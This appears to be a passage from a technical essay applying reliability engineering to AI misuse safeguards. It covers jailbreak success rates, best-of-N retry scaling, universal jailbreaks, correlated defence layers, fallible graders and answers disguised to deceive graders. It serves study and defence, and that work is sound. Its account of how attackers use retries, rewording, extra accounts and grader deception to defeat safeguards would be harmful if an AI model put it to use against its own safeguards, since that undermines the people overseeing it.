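There are too many possible answers to add up, so Kapoor and colleagues follow only the most likely choices for a limited number of tokens. In their main setting, they keep at most two choices at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 partial answers. They tested four small models on 100 harmful requests. All four had a success rate of 0% when they always chose the most likely next token, but their harmful reachability ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, a factor of about 100.

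To check the measure, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model. Prompts with higher reachability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 would be a perfect match). The measure therefore helps predict future failures, but it estimates f(x) imprecisely. Eight tokens may show that a model has begun to comply, but not whether the finished answer would be useful. The method also needs the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders often cannot obtain for closed models, and it leaves out any separate classifiers. It does not measure p(x), the mix of requests that real users send.

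### What the rates are good for

A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however many attempts were made. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to find examples, not to measure a rate. Developers can use the examples to retrain a classifier. NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse data from a large public contest, says such contests also help improve later security tests.

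Success rates can also rank models that face the same attackers, rules and grader. In Gray Swan's November contest, the rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%, a 38-fold difference. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, so they couldn't choose targets by reputation. Grading errors could explain much of the lowest rate but hardly the highest. Smaller gaps are less reliable. Without confidence bounds and the grader's error rates for each model, we can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4% on chemical weapons, is better than GPT-6.2 Sol, at 2.3%.

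Developers can also repeat a fixed test after each change to a safeguard to check whether the safeguard has become weaker against known attacks. The results become less informative if developers train on the test, which is why MLCommons and Gray Swan keep their attack prompts private. Fixed tests also don't show how well a safeguard resists attackers who adapt. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk that promotes Gray Swan's contests as the remedy, warns that good scores on fixed tests can create a false sense of security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, instead ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak.

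## How much testing would show that a safeguard rarely fails?

A developer could support a claim of low PFD by testing the safeguard on harmful requests until it has handled enough of them without a failure. Reliability engineers have a standard way to calculate how many tests are enough. The tester draws demands at random from the operational profile, here the mix of harmful requests that real users send, and counts the failures.

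### The rule of three

If the true probability of failure is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the limit that applied earlier to random samples of traffic therefore applies to the PFD too, with 95% confidence:

PFD ≤ 3 / n

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same multipliers for the SIL bands. Applied to the earlier examples, the rule gives:

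| Target PFD | Where it comes from | Clean tests needed, 95% | Clean tests needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | The running example's assumed PFD | 300 | 460 |
| 5 × 10⁻³ per campaign | The biological weapons example | 600 campaigns | 920 campaigns |
| 10⁻⁴ | The upper limit of the SIL 4 band | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | One harmful answer a year at 10,000 demands a day | 11 million | 17 million |

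Eleven million tests is three years' worth of harmful requests in the running example. The campaign row lists far fewer tests, but each one is a complete campaign. At 500 prompts each, 600 campaigns require 300,000 prompts, and whoever writes them has to be as persistent as a real attacker.

A safeguard also has to be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. If its PFD is exactly 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, it has only a 5% chance of completing 11 million tests without a failure. If its PFD is ten times lower, the chance is 74%. A single failure raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.7, so the tester would need about 17 million tests in total, with no second failure.

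### The classic limits

Two papers from the early 1990s argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that aircraft and similar systems need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy of such a system running, the first failure would take more than a million years on average to appear. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 114 years.

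Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If testers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later repair removes less risk. In one military control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

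Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for software that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to show that it meets the same requirement. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, and warned that checking each answer for correctness often takes longer than running the program.

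A chatbot comes close to this exception, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. If each takes ten seconds and 1,000 run in parallel, 11 million tests take about 30 hours. The target of one failure a year is also less extreme than an aircraft's. It equals 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ failures an hour, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. But their warning about checking answers fully applies. If a person spent one minute on each answer, checking all 11 million would take about 100 working years.

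IEC 61508 does not require this kind of demonstration, because it relies on prescribed development methods to control software faults. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that software inherits a reliability target from the safety function it performs. They argue that developers should routinely show that their software meets this target, but know of very few who have. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had already recommended measuring software failures per demand for systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

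### Evidence from before the tests

Developers usually have some evidence about a safeguard before they test it. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the PFD, and then update it with the test results. But a confident enough prior can produce almost any conclusion. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) therefore ask assessors to state only the probabilities they can justify, then find the least favourable prior that agrees with those statements.

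Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a safeguard's PFD is at most 10⁻⁷, and has no view on how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the least favourable assumption is that this 10% is all at a PFD of about 1 in 29,000, because a safeguard with that PFD has a fair chance of passing every test but could still fail often enough afterwards to matter. The probability that the next demand fails is then at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. About 230,000 tests without a failure would lower this limit to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. An assessor who started from ignorance would need about 3.7 million to reach the same expected value, which is a weaker claim than the 95% bound.

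The saving comes from the 90%, so the assessor has to justify it. One source could be a developer's record with earlier products. If all n earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will as (n + 1) / (n + 2), so ten successes out of ten would justify 92%. But AI developers have no such record. Even the lowest rate in the previous section, about 5 in a million attempts, is 18 times the running example's target, and it counts only serious weaknesses.

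### The mix of requests

The rule of three holds only if the tests have the same mix of inputs as real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the match must be exact. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches on a hidden maintenance mode in the software, which stops the safety function from working. The operating records contain no example of that combination, so the software could have a perfect record and still fail in a new plant where the combination occasionally occurs.

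A jailbreak missing from the test set has the same effect. If 1 in 1,000 real harmful requests uses a wording that always gets past the safeguard, the PFD is at least 0.001, or ten harmful answers a day in the running example. Passing any number of tests on other wordings would not reveal this.

Small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get past any safeguard. Rewording one question raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

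OpenAI's simulated deployments are the closest thing to operational-profile testing for a chatbot. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million real conversations from four releases and had the next model regenerate the last answer in each. The forecast rates of bad behaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. Most of that error came from differences between the test setup and the live service. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

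This method works for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary traffic. At the running example's prevalence, 1.3 million requests would include only about 13 harmful ones. Collecting 11 million harmful requests from real traffic would take three years, even if the developer could recognise every one. The developer would therefore have to write most of the test requests, and would not know how closely they matched the real mix of harmful requests. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

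### Independent tests and a fixed system

Automated testers often produce many variants of the same attack. Suppose a set of 30,000 prompts contains 300 basic attacks with 100 variants each, and all the variants of an attack succeed or fail together. The set then amounts to 300 independent tests, and if none of the attacks succeeds, the result supports a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes independence as a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to the same state between them. A tester can open a fresh conversation for every prompt, but real users continue old conversations, and some chatbots remember earlier ones.

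When tests may be correlated, a longer run of successes can be less reassuring, because strongly correlated tests would also produce such a run. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence as successful tests accumulate.

The safeguard must also stay the same. A chatbot's answers can vary randomly as long as the probability of failure is constant. But developers retrain classifiers and replace models, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount. To be as sure of the new version as of the old one, the developer would have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

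### A grader that makes mistakes

Ladkin and Littlewood require that testing detect every failure and raise no false alarms. Automatic graders do not meet this requirement. The next table shows how grading errors affect the 95% bound after 11 million tests in which the safeguard never actually failed.

| Grader | Failures reported | Upper bound on PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Misses 1 failure in 10 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
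| Wrongly reports 1 harmless answer in 1,000, no correction | About 11,000 | 10⁻³ |
| The same, after subtracting the exactly known error rate | About 11,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

If the grader misses 1 failure in 10, the bound rises only slightly, to 3 / (0.9n), and 12.2 million tests would restore the original target. Wrongly reporting 1 harmless answer in 1,000 as a failure is far worse, because nearly all the answers are harmless. The uncorrected bound is then about 3,700 times the target. In a set of 300 tests, the same grader would usually raise no false alarms, so a developer might not notice the problem until the targets became stricter.

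*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting the measured rate with the same formula as for prevalence, using grader error rates estimated from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. For common failures, a few hundred labels can be enough. Here the number of false alarms varies by chance, and in about one in 20 series of tests it would exceed its average by 170 or more. Variation that large would hide three real failures even if the developer knew the error rate exactly. Measuring the error rate to within 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ would take tens of billions of labelled answers.

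Checking only the reported answers by hand is more practical. At a minute each, 11,000 answers would take about 180 hours. But the reviewers would have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1 in 1,000 false alarms, about 11 would remain, still too many for the target.

Real graders are often much worse than the one in the table. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automatic grader had marked as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. Most of the answers came from attacks on four models with downloadable weights. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), almost all the apparent jailbreaks on the 20 hardest prompts were false alarms, which occurred in about 1.4% of answers. No amount of testing with that grader could have shown a failure rate much below 1.4% on those prompts.

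Missed failures have little effect in the table, but that also depends on the grader missing only 1 in 10 failures. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Answers written to deceive graders fooled some of them every time. If a jailbreak makes the chatbot disguise its answers this way, the grader reports no failures, and the clean record is no evidence that the safeguard rarely fails.

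### Forecasting from smaller tests

A test that records only whether each request succeeded discards information, because two refused requests can have very different chances of succeeding on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful answer, and study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests.

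The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

For example, suppose that 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Between the two, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two-thirds again:

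| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest request | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

The developer would probably see no failures among the first 1,000 requests, but could expect the next 100,000 to include one that succeeds about once in every 60 tries.

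Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low, the dangerous direction, 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

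The forecast more comparable to a PFD is the chance of at least one harmful answer when every request is sent once. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 requests were typically off by a factor of about 20. With an error that size, a forecast of one harmful answer a year could mean 20 a year or one in 20 years. Most of these results also concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. A smaller check sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key word. Its forecasts for the riskiest request were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

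Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

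Other researchers search for the inputs that cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for school mathematics problems generated from templates, and estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest events and then gives an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety.

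*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely rare behaviour is from a model's answers alone. Its method finds inputs that produce moderately bad behaviour, searches near them for inputs that produce worse, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps. It produced estimates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from as few as 200 answers. But the behaviour tested was excessively long output, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

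All these methods reduce the number of tests, but none supplies the operational profile. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later real requests come from the same distribution, and they leave out attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers. Angell and colleagues checked their forecasts for unseen requests by randomly splitting one set of reworded questions in two, which guarantees that both parts have the same mix.

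## What happens to the number when an attacker chooses the demands?

A person who wants a harmful answer can look for wordings that get past the safeguard and use only those, whereas nobody picks the kind of overheating in a chemical vessel that its valve handles worst. The PFD is the average of f(x), the safeguard's chance of failing on wording x, weighted by p(x), the share of requests that use that wording. An attacker chooses p(x), so one who knows the wording that the safeguard fails on most often, and uses only that one, raises the PFD to the maximum of f(x).

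In an earlier example, a classifier missed two of 1,000 wordings, which gave a PFD of 0.002 if all wordings were equally common. An attacker who knows one of the two missed wordings succeeds on the first attempt. An attacker who knows neither, and tries the wordings in random order without repeats, needs about 334 attempts on average and at most 999.

### Retries

Very different safeguards can have the same failure rate of 1% per attempt. For three invented safeguards, the next table gives the chance that a randomly chosen request has succeeded at least once.

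| Safeguard | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If every request has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At 1% per attempt, someone who tries 500 times is almost certain to succeed. If instead 1% of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, retrying a failed request gains nothing. A test that sends 1,000 different requests once each would find about ten failures of the safeguard in either case, so its result would not show which case applies.

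A classifier that always treats the same text the same way resembles the last row, as long as the attacker repeats a request word for word. A chatbot's own refusals vary randomly, so an unchanged request may succeed on a later try. Rewording the request gives the attacker another chance against either one.

### How success grows in experiments

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when it received each one once, in plain wording. At least one variation had worked for 41% of the requests after 100 attempts each, and for 78% after 10,000. The success rate rose more slowly than it would have if all requests had been equally vulnerable, since 41% after 100 attempts would then have become practically 100% long before 10,000. But it did rise, which it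 would not have done if each request had always succeeded or always failed.

Hughes and colleagues found that the curve roughly follows a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this shape using the same data. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially. The average over all requests shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests break early and the hard ones remain. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of hard requests. All of them broke within the permitted number of attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

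The spread of difficulty also makes forecasts possible. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate it from n attempts per request and then calculate

share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n / N)^α

where a small α means that many requests are very hard to break. For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 13% will still be unbroken after 1,000. Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points, because it treated every request that had survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single try was ahead after 15.

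Their formula assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found a case that no single beta distribution could describe, in which some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded only rarely.

A strong attack may change the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose that after k attempts

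share unbroken ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

With no attack or a weak one, μ is zero and the share of requests still unbroken falls slowly with repeated attempts, as a power law. With a strong attack on a weaker model, μ is positive and the share falls exponentially, because even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of being broken on each attempt. If μ were 0.001, fewer than 1% of requests would remain unbroken after 5,000 attempts. Under attack, the share fell exponentially for Llama-3.2-3B but still followed a power law for a stronger OpenAI model.

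*Escaping Alignment* disputes both curves. In its experiments, the exponent of the supposed power law kept rising, from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. It attributes the exponential part to the limited number of test requests. Once every request but the hardest has succeeded, the curve depends on that request alone, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. Under stricter grading, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded. But even 10,000 failed attempts would show only that a request's chance of success is below about 0.03% per attempt, not that it is zero.

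Attackers don't always need to vary their wording. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests. None succeeded on a single try, according to their strictest grader for this test, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) repeated 60 requests up to ten times each on three small models. After ten tries, 93% of the requests had still not succeeded on Qwen3 4B, 90% on Llama 3.2 3B and 48% on Phi-3 Mini.

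Topol also estimated the hazard, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds if all earlier ones have failed. It fell for Phi-3 Mini and stayed roughly flat for the other two, although only six requests succeeded against Llama and four against Qwen. The hazard can fall because the easiest requests succeed first, even if the model doesn't become more resistant.

Retries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will report at least one success for 63% of requests after 100 attempts, even if the safeguard never failed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it picks one answer out of many. Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves.

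Most of these curves come from small or older models, so their numbers should not be applied to current ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A safeguard therefore has no single failure rate that holds for all attackers. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes success as levelling off as attackers use more computing power.

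A company can also limit retries by banning the user. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failed attempt carries a 2% risk of a ban. A person with one account who keeps trying until they succeed or are banned has about a 34% chance of success. With ten accounts, the chance is about 98%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

### A jailbreak that everyone has

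Retrying is slow, but once one person finds a jailbreak, everyone else can skip that effort. A published universal jailbreak is a common-cause failure, because the same weakness defeats the safeguard for everyone who uses the jailbreak. Suppose again that one appears every 100 days and takes five days to block. Suppose also that during those five days, 30% of the running example's harmful requests use it, and it works 90% of the time.

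| Period | PFD | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95 ordinary days | 0.01 | 100 |
| 5 days after publication | 0.28 | 2,770 |
| Average over 100 days | 0.023 | 234 |

The average PFD is in the SIL 1 band, but about 59% of the harmful answers occur in 5% of the time. For people who have the jailbreak, the failure probability during those five days is 0.9. A test series run entirely on ordinary days would miss the problem.

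Publication may also attract people who would not otherwise have made harmful requests. Suppose demand doubles to 20,000 requests a day during the five days, and all the additional requests use the jailbreak. The service then averages about 680 harmful answers a day over the 100 days. Multiplying the average demand rate by the time-averaged PFD gives only about 410 a day, because demand is highest when the protection is weakest. The same kind of error arises with the faulty thermometer that both overheats a vessel and disables its valve.

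In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues expected such clusters because some weaknesses allow many further breaches with little effort after the first. This breaks the usual statistical assumption that failures are independent, so ten harmful answers from one shared jailbreak provide much less evidence about the safeguard's general failure rate than ten unrelated ones.

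A shared service has one advantage over valves in separate plants because its developer can block a jailbreak for all users at once. But attackers may have other jailbreaks ready. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), researchers removed the most effective jailbreaks from a shared collection, and attackers who chose well among the rest still succeeded about half the time across 15 models. Developers also cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

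### Layers that fail together

Several layers of protection can compensate for the weakness of each one, but only if they fail on different requests. If two layers each fail on 1% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Engineers allow for common-cause failures with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each layer's failures that also defeat the other. For two layers with the same failure probability p, a simple version of the calculation is

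PFD ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The βp term covers the failures with a common cause, and the squared term covers independent failures that happen to coincide. With p at 1%, the results are:

| β | PFD of both layers together | Harmful answers a day in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 11 |
| 50% | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 50 |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 100 |

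If 10% of failures have a common cause, the result is about eleven times worse than if all failures were independent. Three independent layers with a PFD of 0.0065 each seemed enough to meet the earlier target of one harmful answer a year. If 10% of each layer's failures are shared by all three, the combined PFD cannot fall below 0.00065, about 2,400 times the target.

Layers can also fail together without a common fault, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each layer independently misses a tenth of these and catches everything else. Each layer then has a PFD of 1%, but both fail on 0.1% of requests (10% × 10% × 10%), ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent across all requests.

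There is good reason to doubt that a chatbot's layers are independent, since one company may train them all on the same known attacks and several may read the same text. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, one participant passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. That would be very unlikely if every success required separate layers to fail by coincidence, but we can't determine β from a success like this.

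A developer could estimate the overlap by collecting attacks that got past one layer and testing them on the other layer alone. Of 1,000 such attacks, about 10 would also get past the second layer if the layers were independent, and about 108 would if β were 10%. This test needs far fewer successful attacks on the whole system than measuring the combined PFD directly. The attacks would have to come from people trying to defeat both layers, because attacks designed for one layer would probably make the overlap look too small.

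Layers can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues cite earlier work on "forced diversity", in which developers deliberately build programs so that one is strong where the other is weak. If no wording defeats both layers, their combined PFD is zero even though each fails 1% of the time. An output classifier may offer some of this diversity because it reads the answer instead of the disguised request, and account bans may too because they respond to a person's behaviour over many attempts.

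### Effort instead of time

Long before chatbots, Littlewood and colleagues asked whether reliability measures could describe security. They wanted to measure how a system behaves under attack instead of rating how its developers had built it. They found time a poor basis for this, since a weak system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which includes money, time, experience and ability. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* adds education, computing time and hours of work to the list.

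If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of reliability is

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. It does not measure how much effort attackers spend each month. Reliability engineers similarly separate PFD from demand rate. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, where the frequency of demands should not affect anyone's judgement of how well the protection system works.

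Measuring effort also accounts for attacks that a count of prompts would miss. An attacker can practise on a different system, such as a downloaded model, and then need only one prompt on the real target. Failed attempts can also be valuable, because someone who has tried half of all possible passwords has information they can use or sell, even without a breach.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that an attacked system could ever have a fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that fail and invent new ones. The hazard, or the attackers' chance of success as they continue, falls if they try their most promising ideas first and rises if they learn from their failures. These effects might cancel out and leave the hazard roughly constant, but only data could show whether they do.

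Another open question was whether unlimited effort always leads to a breach. The retry table includes cases of both outcomes. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, R(e) falls to zero. If 99% of requests can never succeed, R(e) stays at 0.99 for an attacker who can only repeat one randomly chosen request. Littlewood and colleagues proposed experiments with "tame" attackers to study such questions. *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot experiment to see whether collecting the data was feasible.

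### Malevolent action in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider attackers, but only in a limited way. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* lists the relevant clauses of the 2010 edition. Engineers must identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats. If they identify threats, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. The standard refers them to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on both analyses.

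The chapter describes how an intruder could affect each part of the safety calculation by creating a hazard, making an existing one more frequent, or disabling the safety function. If engineers expect a reactor to overheat once a year and an intruder makes it overheat every day, their estimate of the demand rate is wrong. If the intruder also blocks the temperature sensor, their estimate of the PFD is wrong too. The chapter concludes that the clauses are too weak to prevent known kinds of attack because they require no specific protective measures. IEC 61511 goes further and requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks identified.

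According to IEC (2026), the third edition of IEC 61508 keeps this division between safety and security. The draft scope that BSI reproduces calls protective measures "essential" where a cybersecurity risk is foreseeable, but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards. A member of the standard's maintenance teams complained in a 2022 mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that the draft essentially left cybersecurity out.

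CENELEC and IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), a report on using safety and security standards together, assigns unintentional risks to safety and intentional threats to security. Safety calculations can then assume that someone else has dealt with the attackers. The OPC Foundation, an industry group that publishes standards for exchanging data between machines, states this assumption in a functional safety specification, which it says is meaningful only if other measures adequately reduce the risk of attack.

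A plant can treat safety and security separately because its valve protects against overheating, while its security measures protect the valve from tampering. With a chatbot, the attack is often the demand itself. If a developer handled all attacks under a separate security standard, the safety function would have few demands left.

### Casual and determined users

A per-request PFD is still meaningful for people who try once and give up, because their failure rate per request is also the failure rate per person. The three safeguards in the retry table respond differently to 500 attempts, but they work equally well against people who make only one. If 9,500 such people arrive each day and the PFD is 0.01, about 95 of them will get a harmful answer.

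Littlewood and colleagues offer some support for this view. When many attackers arrive one after another and each makes little effort, the system's owner may reasonably treat breaches as a steady random process. The past failure rate would then be a good guide to the future rate, as in ordinary reliability work.

It is harder to establish whether most harmful requests come from casual users. Casual users could be most of the people who send such requests and still send only a small share of them. Suppose 1,000 people send harmful requests, 950 of them once and 50 of them 500 times each. The 50 determined users send 25,000 of the 25,950 requests, or 96%. At those rates, casual users would send at least half of the requests only if no more than 1 person in 501 were determined. Contest results can't settle the question, because prizes attract persistent people.

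The difference between the two groups also shrinks when someone publishes a jailbreak. A casual user can copy it and succeed on the first try, without the skill or effort that went into finding it. A PFD measured on casual users therefore applies only while they have no effective jailbreak to copy.

How much the attacker's choice of demands matters depends on the hazard. For harassment or hate speech, much of the harm grows with the number of harmful answers, so a PFD measured on casual traffic can help a developer estimate and reduce that harm. For biological weapons, a single determined person may pose more danger than thousands who try once and stop. A PFD averaged over all of them is a poor guide to whether that person will succeed.

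## Is there a better measure than failures per request?

One alternative is to measure how hard it is for a determined person to get harmful help, which researchers have done in hours of work and in dollars. AI companies have also drafted scales that rate how dangerous a particular jailbreak is. These measures need different information and support different decisions.

### From effort to expected harm

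The most complete alternative is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant adds no more than a tolerable amount of expected harm per year, measured in units such as deaths or financial damage. The argument covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks, so the unit is a sustained effort rather than a single prompt.

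The developer has experts choose a set of harmful requests that represents one route to harm. Red-team testers try to get the requests answered, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer doesn't need to count failed attempts separately because that time already includes them.

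Account bans would keep interrupting the tests, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals instead of banning them. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. The developer does retrain its models during the tests, using newly found jailbreaks, every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests. The paper assumes that a novice could not use more than three answers in a day.

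An "uplift model" then converts these results into expected harm:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm from each successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds. Success means causing the harm, which takes more than obtaining an answer. The developer calculates the result with and without the assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

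Safeguards enter the model as a delay. If a novice could fulfil Q requests a day without safeguards, r requests would take r/Q days. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion. The model assumes that the same answers are equally useful however long they took to get:

p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

### An invented example

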